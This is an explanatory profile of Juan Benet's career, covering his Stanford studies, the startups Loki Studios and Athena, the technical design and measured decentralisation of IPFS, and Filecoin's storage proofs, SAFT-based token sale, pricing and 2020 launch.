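# Juan Benet's career: from Stanford computer science to Protocol Labs

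## What did Juan Benet study and build before 2014?

Juan Benet is an American computer scientist who founded and runs Protocol Labs, a company that researches and builds computer networks, as its chief executive. He created the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a system for storing and sharing files without a central server, and Filecoin, a network on which people pay one another for disk space. Before creating either, he worked on a mobile game and then on an online map of human knowledge. His work on the map led him to the problem that IPFS addresses. He often appears in sources from those years as Juan Batiz-Benet.

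Protocols, which come up throughout Benet's work, are sets of rules that let computers exchange messages even when different people wrote their software. Web browsers use one called HTTP to request a page from a server at a particular address. If the server's owner switches it off or moves the file, the link breaks. According to Fortune's *Juan Benet*, written when the magazine chose him for its "40 Under 40" list, Benet wants to improve on HTTP and eventually replace it. He favours peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send data directly to each other, so no single machine has to hold everything or stay online.

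A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one, so a hash works well as a name for a file. Someone can ask a network for the file with a certain hash, accept it from any stranger who has a copy, and recompute the hash to check that it's the right file. Engineers call this content addressing. In Y Combinator's *IPFS, CoinList, and the Filecoin ICO with Juan Benet and Dalton Caldwell* (2017), a podcast from the startup accelerator that backed him, Benet said that people want to address things "by what they are, not where they are".

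A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The computers add entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry visibly invalidates every later block. A token, such as bitcoin, is a unit of value whose ownership the ledger records. Benet's first two startups used neither blockchains nor tokens, which entered his work with Filecoin.

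### Stanford

Benet earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Stanford in 2010. He concentrated on distributed systems, in which many separate machines work together, according to MITCNC's *Juan Benet*, a speaker biography from the MIT Club of Northern California. He also spent two summers doing research on campus. He worked with Monica Lam on private data sharing and with Phil Levis on routing protocols for wireless sensor networks, in which small radio devices pass their readings from one to the next. These protocols decide which path a reading takes when no central machine directs the traffic, a problem closely related to those he took up later. He told Y Combinator that he had also looked into why peer-to-peer networks such as Skype worked, and that he thought the potential of the field was "vastly underutilized".

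He also minored in drama, for which he staged *wAsted*, an adaptation of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* about plastic pollution. The script is on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone can propose changes to it. These details come from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk (2020), whose profile of Benet is the fullest account of his early career. Much of the profile rests on what Benet told its reporter, and CoinDesk's parent company had invested in Protocol Labs.

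It is unclear whether Benet also has a master's degree. *Juan Benet*, his entry on Protocol Labs' research site, lists a master's in computer science from Stanford in 2012. *Cyril Delattre* (2023), a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with a Protocol Labs manager, also credits him with the degree but dates it to 2011. According to MITCNC, he completed one year of the programme and then took a leave of absence to work on his first company. CoinDesk reports that he "walked away" from the programme.

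The sources establish that Benet earned a bachelor's degree, but not that he finished a master's. He could have returned from his leave of absence, since he seems to have left his first company at the end of 2011. But MITCNC's biography mentions Protocol Labs, so it dates from 2014 or later and would normally have included a degree from 2012. None of the four sources is a registrar's record. The Stanford interview comes closest, but a class year beside Benet's name in a conversation with someone else is thin evidence, especially when his own company gives a different year.

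### Loki Studios

Benet started his first company, Loki Studios, in Palo Alto with other Stanford students and was its chief technology officer. Ivan Lee, the chief executive, had also taken leave from a master's in computer science, according to C2SV's conference biography *Ivan Lee* (2016). CoinDesk dates the company to 2010 and IBTimes UK to 2011. Wikipedia's *Juan Benet (computer scientist)* lists Benet in the job from January 2010 to December 2011, which is weak evidence for the exact months but agrees with CoinDesk on the starting year.

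Loki made one game, Geomon, in which players caught, trained and traded monsters and made them fight each other. The game used the phone's location to bring in local conditions. Different creatures appeared depending on the time, weather and place, according to the company description in Xconomy's *Yahoo! Acquires Loki Studios for Undisclosed Sum* (2013). The game was free to download, and Loki made money by selling improvements for players' characters.

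CoinDesk reports that Loki raised a seed round (a startup's first outside investment) and grew to seven employees. The venture firm DCM invested in Loki from a $100 million fund for companies working on Android phones. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Three game devs named as beneficiaries of DCM funding*, each company in the fund's first group received between $250,000 and $5 million, but DCM did not disclose how much Loki received.

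At the time of the sale, people familiar with the company put the game's sign-ups at roughly 300,000, according to Mattermark's *Loki Studios, Maker of Location-Aware Mobile Games, Acquired by Yahoo!*. Datasaur, a company that Lee founded later, credits the game with 1 million users and a profit. The lower figure is safer because it dates from the time of the sale, and a founder's company has a reason to overstate the number. Mattermark also noted that Loki had last updated the iPhone version in July 2012, ten months before the sale, which does not suggest rapid growth.

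Yahoo bought Loki on 10 May 2013 for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Yahoo acquires location-based mobile gaming company Loki Studios* (2013) treated the deal as an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get the staff. Yahoo then shut down Loki's game, Geomon. IBTimes UK later described it as the game that should have been Pokémon Go, the location-based monster game that became a worldwide hit in 2016.

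Benet did not join Yahoo when it bought Loki Studios. He was not among the seven people who signed the farewell note on Loki's website. Mattermark left him off its list of founders, although FinSMEs' *Loki Studios Acquired by Yahoo!* (2013) named him as co-founder and chief technology officer two days after the sale. If Wikipedia's dates are right, he had left about seventeen months before the sale. He can fairly claim to have co-founded Loki, but he probably had little to do with selling it.

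### A table of ten problems

Benet traces his change of direction to one day in Loki's office, well before the sale. He told CoinDesk that he became "really, really frustrated with the state of the world" and began scribbling a table of ten hard problems that needed solving at once. He asked why people go hungry, why they vote against their own interests, and why the way society arranges capital produces such inequality. He said he saw these things differently from most of his peers, who had never lived outside the United States or experienced corruption and weak rule of law.

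Benet decided that the problems on his list came down to learning, knowledge and education, and in particular to whether people can tell what is true. CoinDesk reports no argument for this conclusion, which is not obvious, since hunger usually has more to do with income and war than with what people know. The decision led him to drop games from his plans and turn to tools for handling knowledge.

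He first spent a year contributing to free software projects and studying the history of the internet. He came to believe that the modern web had subverted the internet's democratic aims, and that proprietary software, whose owners restrict how others may use and change it, was "malicious" because it locked ideas away.

### Athena

Athena, his second startup, was meant to be a learning system that anyone could use and extend. The only date for its founding, 2012, comes from IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency wiki. A 2012 founding leaves little time for a full year off after Loki, so either date may be slightly wrong.

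Benet built it with Ali Yahya, who later joined the venture firm a16z, and a third colleague, who described the project in *Athena*, a short retrospective. They treated knowledge as a directed graph, in which each point was a concept and each arrow ran from a concept to another that depended on it. For example, multiplication would point to fractions, and fractions to probability. A learner could mark what she already knew, choose what she wanted to learn, and see the routes from one to the other. CoinDesk compares this to Khan Academy, the free teaching site, which laid out its subjects as a constellation. The program had no sure way to measure what a learner knew, so it relied partly on what she reported.

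Contributors edited the map like a wiki and attached teaching material from around the web to each concept. Good explanations often come in the middle of long lectures, so the team also built Acorn, a tool that let authors clip, loop and splice videos from YouTube and Vimeo and combine them with images, text and PDFs.

The team mapped computer science and mathematics classes at Stanford, and students there used the maps, but the project went no further. CoinDesk attributes the failure to funding going to competing education companies such as Coursera and Udacity. Benet's colleague instead blames a "lack of focus on developing users". The two explanations are compatible, since investors had little reason to back a product with few users when its rivals were signing up large numbers of people for whole courses. Athena also relied on its readers to draw the maps, so a map was not worth much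 until many of them had contributed. Benet wanted Athena's products to be open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code, but his colleague writes that the team released the core of Acorn and some libraries and kept most of the rest private.

Benet kept a blog during this period, where he worked through unsolved problems in computing. Several posts began with the words "At Athena". In others he listed worthwhile but little-known open source projects and invited readers to help. By early 2014 he was writing mostly about data.

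### The dataset problem

By his own account, Benet was still working in late 2013 on what he called knowledge tools, software to help people learn faster or to help scientists find what is in papers. He noticed that scientists had no good way to manage their datasets. Suppose a laboratory publishes a large table of measurements, forty other groups download it, and the laboratory then corrects an error. Some groups now have the old table and some the new one, and readers of their papers cannot tell which version each group used. If the laboratory's server fails, there may be no official copy left to compare.

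Programmers had already solved both halves of this problem for themselves. Git is a version control system, which records the history of a set of files. Each time a programmer saves a version, Git stores a snapshot under a hash and links it to the previous snapshot. Anyone with a copy of the project can see what changed and when, or go back to an earlier state. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer protocol for moving large files. It cuts a file into pieces, and people who are still downloading share the pieces they already have. Each computer checks every piece against its hash, so it can accept data from strangers. A popular file gets easier to obtain because every new downloader is also a source.

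Benet wanted to combine Git's version control with BitTorrent's file distribution, because neither was enough alone. Git suits source code, which is small. A copy of a Git project normally includes its whole history, which quickly becomes unmanageable for a dataset of many gigabytes. BitTorrent handles large datasets easily but doesn't track versions. Each torrent describes one fixed set of files, so a corrected dataset needs a new torrent.

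Researchers at the University of Maryland (2015) who were building a system called DataHub also found that scientists rarely used Git and similar programs for datasets, and that most tracked versions by hand and accumulated duplicates. Benet's first attempt at a solution was a program called *data*, which would let scientists install a dataset with one short command, as programmers already did with software packages. In the program's documentation, also titled *data*, he wrote as jbenet and thanked another GitHub user, colah, for the original idea and an early version.

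The program already named files by their hashes. In one of Benet's examples, three files in a dataset have different names but the same contents. Their hashes are therefore the same, so *data* fetches the contents once and copies them twice. He then overwrites one file and runs a check, which fails because the hash no longer matches.

*Data + Datadex @ ScienceExchange* (Batiz-Benet, 2014), the slides for a talk that March, listed seven problems in data management, with distribution, versioning and permanence at the top. In them, Benet admitted that *data* was "cutting corners to ship" and called its version control a "poor man's git". Storage was its weak point. It uploaded every dataset to S3, Amazon's storage service, so the files still depended on one company's servers. His top priority was to replace S3 with a distributed file system, which he summarized as "p2p + bittorrent + git = gfs".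 Within months he had written a paper describing such a system, called IPFS.

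## How did IPFS become a company, and how does it work?

Before the paper appeared, Benet had already decided to build IPFS inside a company. On 9 April 2014, a few weeks after his talk about *data*, he applied to Y Combinator, which invests small sums in startups and coaches them for three months. He told Y Combinator in 2017 that he had applied with a single plan for IPFS, Filecoin and a company called Protocol Labs. The company would make money by keeping a portion of the currency in its networks. This business model was unusual in 2014, and Benet could think of only Ethereum and "a couple other groups" that had come up with it.

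Benet founded Protocol Labs in May and spent the summer in Y Combinator's programme. The IPFS paper came out in July. A first paper on Filecoin followed that summer, before Demo Day, when the startups pitch to investors.

Benet said he started a company because he saw only two other places to do the work, a university or Google. He thought a university would have called the project too ambitious and told him to publish on "one little thing". Google funded plenty of protocol research, but IPFS was meant to reduce large companies' control over data, which went against Google's interests. He wanted an organisation that Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, might have joined instead of working alone. There is a partial counterexample to his view of universities in his own paper, where he describes AFS, a distributed file system that began as an academic project, as widely successful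 and still in use.

The company had little money at first. In a September 2023 talk in Iceland, transcribed in Protocol Labs' *PL*, Benet said Y Combinator contributed about $120,000. He said $600,000 supported about twelve people for about two years, until the company raised a funding round in 2016. That is $25,000 per person per year if all twelve were there throughout, so either the team grew slowly or people worked for very little.

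Accounts differ on when the venture firms Union Square Ventures and BlueYard invested. Benet lists one funding round between Y Combinator and the 2017 token sale, which makes 2016 the most likely year, but he does not name its investors.

Benet planned to build IPFS and Filecoin together. But interest in cryptocurrencies was fading in 2014 and IPFS attracted more attention, so he built IPFS first and did little on Filecoin for two years. When he went back to Filecoin, some colleagues saw it as a distraction from IPFS.

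Benet also got to know the founders of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. According to Early Days of Ethereum, a site about that network's origins, Vitalik Buterin and Gavin Wood stayed with him in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2014. That date may be a year too early, because the site also quotes an October 2014 update in which Wood wrote that he and Buterin would be staying in the area the following January and February. He also wrote that he looked forward to discussing data sharing with "Juan of IPFS". The site dates the first release of IPFS to February 2015.

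### How a file gets its address

*IPFS* (Benet, 2014) combines Git and BitTorrent with an index taken from Kademlia, a design for peer-to-peer networks. Benet claims only one new protocol, BitSwap, which governs how nodes (the computers running the software) swap data.

IPFS first splits a file into blocks, 256 KiB each by default, as Trautwein, Raman and colleagues explain in *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022). It hashes each block, then creates a small object, the root, that lists those hashes in order. The root's own hash is the file's address. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle DAG, a graph whose links are hashes and never form a loop.

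Take a file of 1 MiB, which makes exactly four blocks, and change one byte in the third:

| Part | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | A | A |
| Block 2 | B | B |
| Block 3 | C | **X** |
| Block 4 | D | D |
| Root (a list of the four hashes above) | R | **S** |

Two of the five hashes change, because the third block has new contents and the root now lists X instead of C. Someone who already has the old file needs only the new root and the new block, which holds a quarter of the data. The old version keeps its address, R. If the file is in a folder, the hashes of that folder and every folder above it also change, because a folder is also a list of hashes. Another kind of object, the commit, links each version to the previous one, which gives scientists the dataset history that Benet had set out to provide.

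Adding a byte can change more blocks than altering one. A new byte at the start of the file pushes all the others one place along, so all four blocks change and the last byte spills into a fifth. Benet's paper therefore suggests other ways to cut a file, such as Rabin fingerprints, which choose the cutting points from patterns in the data. The cuts then move with the contents, so most blocks stay the same.

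Because of this flexibility, two people can cut the same file differently and get different roots, and so different addresses for identical contents. Shipyard (2026), the group that now maintains the main IPFS program, added presets in February 2026 that fix the settings so that the same data gets the same hash.

### Finding a file and fetching it

A hash identifies a file but not who has it, so IPFS finds the holders through a distributed hash table (DHT), an index split among the nodes. Every node's identifier is also a hash, so the software can measure how close a node is to a piece of content. It compares the two hashes bit by bit, writes a 1 wherever they differ, and reads the result as a distance, which is unrelated to geography. For example, 1010 and 1001 differ in their last two places, which gives 0011, or 3. The numbers 1010 and 0010 differ only in the first place, but that gives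 1000, or 8, so they are further apart.

To offer a file, a node looks for the 20 nodes closest to the file's hash and gives each a provider record, a note that it has the file. To get the file, another node first queries the nodes it is already connected to. If none has the file, it queries the three nodes closest to the hash that it knows of. They reply with the provider record or with the identifiers of still closer nodes, which it queries next. Benet puts the average number of nodes contacted at log₂(n), rounded up, for a network of n nodes, so doubling the network adds one node to the average. For ten million nodes the formula gives 24, although Benet gives 20 in the paper.

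Trautwein and colleagues timed IPFS in 2021 and 2022 using half-megabyte files and computers in six regions. The median time was 33.8 seconds to announce a file and 2.9 seconds to fetch one. That fetch time is tolerable for many purposes but slower than loading a typical web page.

Once two nodes connect, BitSwap takes over. Each sends the other a list of the blocks it wants and checks the hash of every block it receives. To discourage people from taking without giving, the paper has each node keep a ledger of what it has exchanged with every partner. It then works out a debt ratio, r, and from that the probability P of sending the partner another block:

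r = bytes sent / (bytes received + 1)

P = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 3r))

A partner that has given about as much as it has taken (r = 1) gets its block 95% of the time. The chance falls to 50% if it has taken twice as much as it has given (r = 2), and to 5% if it has taken three times as much (r = 3). The formula favors old partners and heavily penalizes new ones. Taken literally, it gives a newcomer that has received a single 256 KiB block and returned nothing a ratio of 262,144, and so practically no chance of a second block. Benet offered the formula as one of many possible strategies. He also noted that nodes could trade in a virtual currency instead of barter, the approach Filecoin takes, but left that for "a future paper".

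### Names for things that change

Content addressing makes it hard to link to anything that people update, such as a newspaper's front page that has a new hash every hour. IPFS handles this with a naming system called IPNS. Each user has a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. The hash of the public key serves as a permanent name. The owner uses that name to publish a signed note containing the latest version's hash, and replaces the note whenever the page changes. Readers can check the signature, so nobody else can redirect the name.

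These names are long strings of random characters. The paper's main remedy is to let the owner of an ordinary domain name point it at an IPFS address, but this again relies on the existing domain system and the organisations that run it. Benet told Y Combinator that this is hard to avoid, because a name on a billboard only works if everyone in the world agrees on what it refers to. He would rather people used readable names only as a starting point and linked to things by hash from then on.

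### Why files disappear

The paper ends with the hope of a "Permanent Web" in which links do not die. The design guarantees only that an address will never lead to the wrong file, and the file may well be unavailable. When someone adds a file to IPFS, it stays on their computer, and the network stores only a record of where to find it. These provider records expire after 24 hours unless the owner's node renews them, which it does every 12 hours by default. People who download the file become providers too, but their software may delete it later to free up space.

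A node can "pin" a file, which prevents its own copy from being deleted. Once the last node with a copy goes offline, the hash still identifies the file, but nobody can supply it. Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023) found in *The Cloud Strikes Back* that people requested or announced the vast majority of items on only one to three days, and concluded that most people use IPFS to transfer files rather than store them.

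Many people therefore pay a pinning service to keep their files online, and depend on that company. Infura, which runs servers for blockchain applications, closed its IPFS service on 15 August 2026. MetaMask's *IPFS*, a help page from a cryptocurrency wallet, told users to export their list of hashes and pin the files elsewhere before then. Files moved in time kept their hashes, but links through Infura's own web addresses still broke, as Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) had warned. Filecoin sells an alternative to Infura's service, but its warning is correct.

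### libp2p and IPLD

Benet complained to Y Combinator that in 2013 and 2014 he had to rewrite peer-to-peer software that somebody could have written ten years earlier. Existing libraries made too many assumptions, for instance about how a program would send data, and became useless when those assumptions were wrong. After the 2016 funding round, the company began to split IPFS into parts that other projects could use separately.

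The most successful is libp2p, which finds other computers, connects to them and encrypts the traffic. It has spread well beyond file sharing, and Shipyard (2025) lists the blockchain networks Ethereum, Filecoin, Celestia and Optimism among its users. Some of Benet's staff had called libp2p a distraction as well, but it is now important to networks that hold far more money than IPFS ever handled. IPLD handles data linked by hashes. It lets a program follow a link from one kind of data to another, such as from a Git history to a blockchain, without a separate tool for each. Filecoin uses it for its own records.

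### How decentralised is it?

The paper describes a network in which "no nodes are privileged" and there is no single point of failure. Researchers can test part of this with a crawler, a program that gets a list of other nodes from each node it contacts, then contacts those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Two teams that crawled the network reached opposite conclusions.

Trautwein and seven colleagues found 464,303 internet addresses using IPFS, spread across 152 countries. Fewer than 2.3% belonged to cloud companies, which rent out computers in data centres, so the researchers inferred that most people ran IPFS on their own machines. Three of the eight worked at Protocol Labs. Balduf and colleagues crawled the network in April and May 2023 and found 79.6% of nodes in the cloud, with three companies hosting 51.9%.

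Much of the disagreement comes from what the teams counted. Suppose a network has two nodes, one in a data centre that keeps the same address all month and one in someone's home that gets a new address every day. After thirty days, a list of every address seen has 31 entries, and only one of them, about 3%, is in the cloud, even though half the network is in the cloud on any given day. Trautwein's team made the first kind of count and Balduf's the second. When Balduf's team applied the first method to their own data, the cloud share fell from 79.6% to 39.9%. That still leaves a wide gap, which may be partly because the 2022 study crawled every half hour, and each extra crawl adds more short-lived home addresses to the list.

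Balduf's count better shows who keeps the network running at a given moment. It leaves out most home users because a crawler finds only nodes that accept connections from strangers, which home routers usually block. But including home users does little to strengthen the case for decentralisation. In the team's traffic records, which include them, cloud machines made up only 35% of addresses but sent at least 85% of the DHT messages. The servers that Protocol Labs ran to speed up searches accounted for 35% of that traffic alone.

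The network proved hard to break in a simulation. When Balduf's team removed 90% of the nodes at random, 96% of the remaining nodes could still reach one another. The network fragmented completely only after the team removed about 60% of the nodes, starting with the best-connected. The simulation did not test whether the files would survive, and nearly 95% of the content had at least one provider in the cloud. Many separate customers rent the cloud machines, so no one company controls the network, but a few hosting companies could seriously damage it by changing their rules.

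The public network has since shrunk. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, counted an average of 8,166 nodes that fully answered a crawler in April 2026. Balduf, who worked on both studies, had found 17,991 in 2023. The two counts may use slightly different cut-offs, but that would not explain a drop of more than half.

### Who maintains IPFS now?

In 2022 Protocol Labs still employed or funded most of the full-time contributors and had written about three quarters of the code. Many of the core maintainers have since formed a separate group, Interplanetary Shipyard, which develops Kubo, the main IPFS program. Shipyard released seven major versions of Kubo in 2025. It said that year's work removed the barriers that had kept IPFS "confined to datacenters", in effect agreeing with Balduf. One change lets a node announce many files together instead of searching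 the DHT separately for each, so a home computer can offer a large collection.

Shipyard has had to narrow its work, however. It announced that it would stop maintaining the Go and JavaScript versions of libp2p on 30 September 2025 and asked the projects that depend on them to help find new maintainers.

Nobody knows how many people use IPFS, because no one runs all of it. Most available figures describe gateways, ordinary websites that fetch IPFS files for people who don't have the software. *Towards Decentralised Cloud Storage with IPFS* (2022) reports that ipfs.io, a gateway run by Protocol Labs, had 3.7 million users and answered 805 million requests a week.

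## How was Filecoin designed, sold and launched?

Filecoin pays people to store strangers' files, which IPFS gives them no reason to do. The design in Benet's 2014 Filecoin paper still relied partly on proof of work, the energy-intensive guessing race that secures bitcoin, according to Filecoin's *Research roadmap 2017* (2017). Protocol Labs' white paper, *Filecoin* (2017), presented a fuller design in the summer of 2017, shortly before the company began selling tokens to the public.

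### A market for disk space

A client who wants to store a file posts a bid on the Filecoin blockchain, and storage providers post offers at prices they choose. When a bid and an offer match, the client sends the file and both sides sign a deal. The network then records which provider holds which piece. Clients who want more safety can pay several providers to keep copies.

Before taking orders, a provider deposits FIL, Filecoin's token, as collateral in proportion to the space it offers. It must then keep publishing proofs that it still has the data, and it loses part of the deposit if a proof is missing or wrong. After too many missed proofs, the network cancels the deal and puts the order back on the market. If nobody can recover the file, the client gets a refund.

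Users pay separately to fetch a file. The seller sends it in small parts and collects a small payment for each, so neither side can cheat the other out of much.

Providers also earn new FIL by adding blocks to the blockchain. In the white paper's design, a provider's chance of adding the next block depends on its storage in use, rather than on computing power as in bitcoin. A provider with 2% of the network's storage in use should therefore add about 2% of the blocks. This gives providers a reason to buy more disks, but also to claim storage they don't have.

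### How the proofs stop cheating

In older schemes for checking storage, a provider must produce randomly chosen parts of a file. A correct response shows only that the provider could obtain the data at that moment. The Filecoin white paper describes three cheats that would pass such a check. The design also had to stop providers from deleting data between checks.

| Cheat | How it works | What blocks it |
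|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One provider poses as several, charges for several copies and keeps one | Proof of replication: every copy has a different encoding |
| Outsourcing attack | The provider keeps nothing and fetches the file from someone else when asked | Proof of replication: encoding the fetched file again takes too long |
| Generation attack | The provider "stores" data that a tiny program can recreate on demand | Proof of replication: encoding the recreated data takes too long |
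| Deleting data between checks | The provider has the data only when a check is due | Proof of spacetime: a chain of proofs covers the whole period |

Proof of replication depends on a step called sealing. The provider encodes the data with its own cryptographic key, in a slow calculation whose steps must run in order. It then publishes a single hash that commits it to the encoded copy. This hash comes from the same kind of hash tree that gives an IPFS file its address. To check the copy, the network picks a random part of it, and the provider must prove that it knows that part and the hashes linking it to the published hash.

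The paper sets sealing to take 10 to 100 times as long as an honest check. If an honest provider takes a minute to complete the check, a cheating provider who has to seal the data again needs at least ten minutes and misses the deadline.

Proof of spacetime shows that the provider kept storing the data over a period of time. Frequent separate checks would flood the blockchain with messages, so the provider runs a series of checks on itself. Each result determines which part of the data the next check tests, so the provider can't prepare the answers in advance. The provider then compresses the series into one short proof and publishes it.

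The proofs don't show that anybody wants the data. A provider could pose as a client, pay itself to store random numbers and pass every check, because it would actually be storing them. The proofs also don't force a provider to hand a file back. The white paper leaves that to the retrieval market, where sellers post no collateral.

### The SAFT and CoinList

Protocol Labs wanted to fund Filecoin's development by selling FIL before the network existed. In the United States, that risked being an illegal sale of securities. Under the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from other people's efforts. Someone who buys a token that doesn't work yet is relying on the developers to finish it.

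The company's solution was the Simple Agreement for Future Tokens (SAFT). Investors pay for a contract, and the developers use the money to build the network. Once the network works, the developers deliver the tokens, which investors may resell to the public. Benet and two co-authors made the legal case for the SAFT in *The SAFT Project* (Batiz-Benet, Clayburgh and Santori, 2017), published in October 2017, after the Filecoin sale had closed. They accept that the contract is a security and must follow securities law. But they argue that the delivered token need not be a security, because the developers have by then done the essential work and many other market forces set the price.

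The paper concedes that later buyers may still hope for a profit. Its argument fits Filecoin less well than a network whose founders had finished and left, because Protocol Labs was to receive its own tokens gradually over six years after launch. This gave the company a reason to keep working on the network and buyers a reason to count on that work.

Protocol Labs and AngelList, a platform for investing in startups, built a website called CoinList to sell the SAFTs. Only accredited investors could buy them. For individuals, that mainly means an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. In *Is FileCoin's $200m ICO the first SEC-compliant token sale?*, the law firm Freshfields described the restriction as a first for a token sale.

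It also shut out many people who had followed and supported the project for years. Benet apologised to them before the sale in a Protocol Labs update, blaming "severe legal restrictions". On legal advice, the company raised the minimum investment from $10 to $500, according to Filecoin's *Update regarding sale mechanics*. After the sale, the company told those who had missed out that they could buy FIL on exchanges at launch or earn it as storage providers.

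### Who was to get the tokens?

The plan allowed for at most 2 billion FIL. Clark (2018), in *Filecoin*, a profile based on the sale documents, gives the split, and Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, quote the release schedules:

| Recipient | Share | FIL | Release after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage providers | 70% | 1.4 billion | Half in the first six years, half of the rest in the next six, and so on |
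| Protocol Labs | 15% | 300 million | Evenly over six years |
| Investors | 10% | 200 million | Over six months to three years |
| Filecoin Foundation | 5% | 100 million | Evenly over six years |

The Filecoin Foundation is a separate organisation that works on the network's governance and gives grants to developers. One of its original purposes was to preserve public data, such as government climate records.

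### The advisor sale

Before the public could buy, Protocol Labs held a private sale for people and firms it called advisors. They included researchers, founders of related companies, friends and potential large customers, as well as the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. Benet wrote that the sale was meant to reward them, secure their long-term commitment and test CoinList. The company had not announced it widely, partly because of unresolved legal questions and partly to keep other people from feeling left out. One advisor then posted a video walking through the purchase, and many people mistakenly thought the main sale had begun.

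The best evidence on who paid what is in *Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack, 2018). Protocol Labs gave the three finance researchers its transaction records on condition of confidentiality. About 150 advisors paid roughly $52 million. The list price was $0.75 per FIL, with discounts of 7.5%, 15% or 30% for release periods of one, two or three years. The average price was $0.57, so most of the money must have bought tokens with the three-year release period.

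In the public sale, buyers could choose six months with no discount, and they got only 20% off for choosing three years. Most chose the shortest period available.

### What did $10,000 buy?

The public price rose as money came in. A commenter under TT's *FILECOIN* (2017), a forum post, copied the rule from the sale document:

price per FIL = the larger of $1 and (total raised ÷ 40 million)

Nobody in the public sale paid $1 per FIL. Clark gives $1 as the starting price, but Howell and colleagues give $1.30. The $1.30 figure follows from the pricing rule, which divided the money raised by 40 million and counted the advisors' $52 million as already raised. An investment of $10,000 would have bought 10,000 FIL at $1 and about 2,137 at $4.68, the price reported on the first day.

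The $4.68 also follows from the rule. Buyers put in $135 million during the first hour, bringing the total to $187 million, and 187 divided by 40 is 4.675. Few people paid that price either, because the company had decided a few days before the sale to charge everyone who bought in the first hour the same average price, so that people would not rush to be first. It then moved the opening from 7 to 10 August to give investors time to consider the change, according to Filecoin's *Sale delayed until Aug 10*.

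Under the pricing rule, raising the total from $52 million to $187 million meant selling 40 million × ln(187/52) tokens, or about 51 million. Dividing the $135 million raised by that number gives an average price of $2.64 per token before discounts. Howell and colleagues found an average of $2.43 after discounts, which is consistent with that figure.

| Buyer | Average price per FIL | FIL for $10,000 |
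|---|---|---|
| Advisors | $0.57 | 17,544 |
| Public, first hour | $2.43 | 4,115 |
| Public, later | $4.61 | 2,169 |

The advisors supplied about a quarter of the money but, based on these averages, got roughly 91 million of the 151 million FIL sold, or about 60%.

Before the public sale opened, a would-be investor writing as eeks had complained in an open letter to the company, *Filecoin Problems and Fixes* (eeks, 2017), that some investors could pay ten times as much as others. That was nearly right, since the rule gives a final price of about $5.15 and an advisor who took the largest discount paid about $0.53. In the letter, eeks also asked why the money was going to a for-profit company and not to the foundation, since nothing guaranteed that the company's interests would match those of people holding FIL.

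Howell and colleagues compare the advisors' discount to the lower prices that early startup investors get in return for taking more risk and providing help. Some advisors had helped build the network, but risk is a much weaker reason for the discount, because the advisor sale ended only nine days before the public sale opened, and the network was no closer to working by then.

### How much did the sale raise?

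The public sale opened at noon Pacific time on 10 August. CoinList failed under the traffic for 8 to 16 minutes in total, according to Filecoin's *First Day Sale Update, Reopening Aug 12, 11:00am PDT* (2017). The company paused the sale after 70 minutes, checked its records and reopened the sale two days later. The sale closed on 7 September.

The sale raised $205.8 million, including $52 million from advisors, according to Filecoin's *Token Sale Completed* (2017). The public therefore paid $153.8 million, 88% of it in the first hour. CoinDesk's *$257 Million* (2017) counted the advisors' $52 million twice and called the total a record. On the first day of the sale, CoinList had also counted some money twice and briefly displayed "250M+ raised" on its page.

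Other large figures reflect changes in exchange rates. Buyers could pay in dollars, bitcoin, ether or Zcash, and most of the public used ether. As cryptocurrency prices moved, the value of everything the company had collected reached $253 million on 2 September, then fell to $233 million by the close of the sale. The $205.8 million figure is the right measure of what investors paid because it values each payment on the day it arrived.

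About 49 million of the 200 million FIL set aside for investors went unsold. An official FAQ in August 2017, quoted by Cohney and colleagues, said that after covering the sale's costs, "We will sell half of the remainder to the public on network launch." That sale would have given supporters excluded by the accreditation rule a chance to buy directly from the company, but it never took place. In *PL's Participation in the Filecoin Economy*, written around the launch, Protocol Labs said that it had chosen not to hold the sale and that in 2017 it had said it "may" hold one, although the FAQ had used the word "will".

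### Three years to mainnet

When the sale closed, Protocol Labs had not yet built the core of the network, including both kinds of proof, and investors waited more than three years for it to launch. Meanwhile, some exchanges traded contracts for future FIL for between $6.90 and $27.66. Based on these prices, Howell and colleagues suggested in 2018 that every group of buyers had got a bargain, but they noted that it was unclear whether genuine SAFTs backed the contracts.

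Filecoin's mainnet, the live version of the network, launched on 15 October 2020. Protocol Labs and the foundation were to receive their tokens over six years from launch, and EconoTimes' *Filecoin Model Estimates 75% Drop in Daily Vesting-Related FIL Inflows* (2026) reports that both release schedules had ended by 15 October 2026, which supports the launch date. According to Cryptonewz (2020), CoinList expected about 3,500 people and organisations to receive FIL at launch, including several hundred who had earned it by testing the network.

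FIL reached $114 within hours of its listing but had dropped to about $46 by the next day, Russo reported in *Clock Starts Ticking for Filecoin Investors to Cash Out*. At $46, a token was worth about 80 times what the average advisor had paid, 19 times the price in the first hour of the token sale and 10 times the later sale price. But investors received their tokens gradually, so they could not sell them all at once.

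The timing of those releases greatly affected how much buyers could sell their tokens for. FIL peaked above $230 in April 2021, when buyers on the six-month schedule received their last tokens. By the end of 2025 it traded below $2, which was less than first-hour buyers had paid but still more than advisors had paid.

### Capacity and use

Six weeks after launch, providers had committed about 1 EiB of storage, or more than a billion gigabytes. Growth might have been faster if they could have got more FIL for collateral. New tokens were scarce, so Protocol Labs began offering providers small loans, but warned that the loans would not meet demand from the fastest-growing providers.

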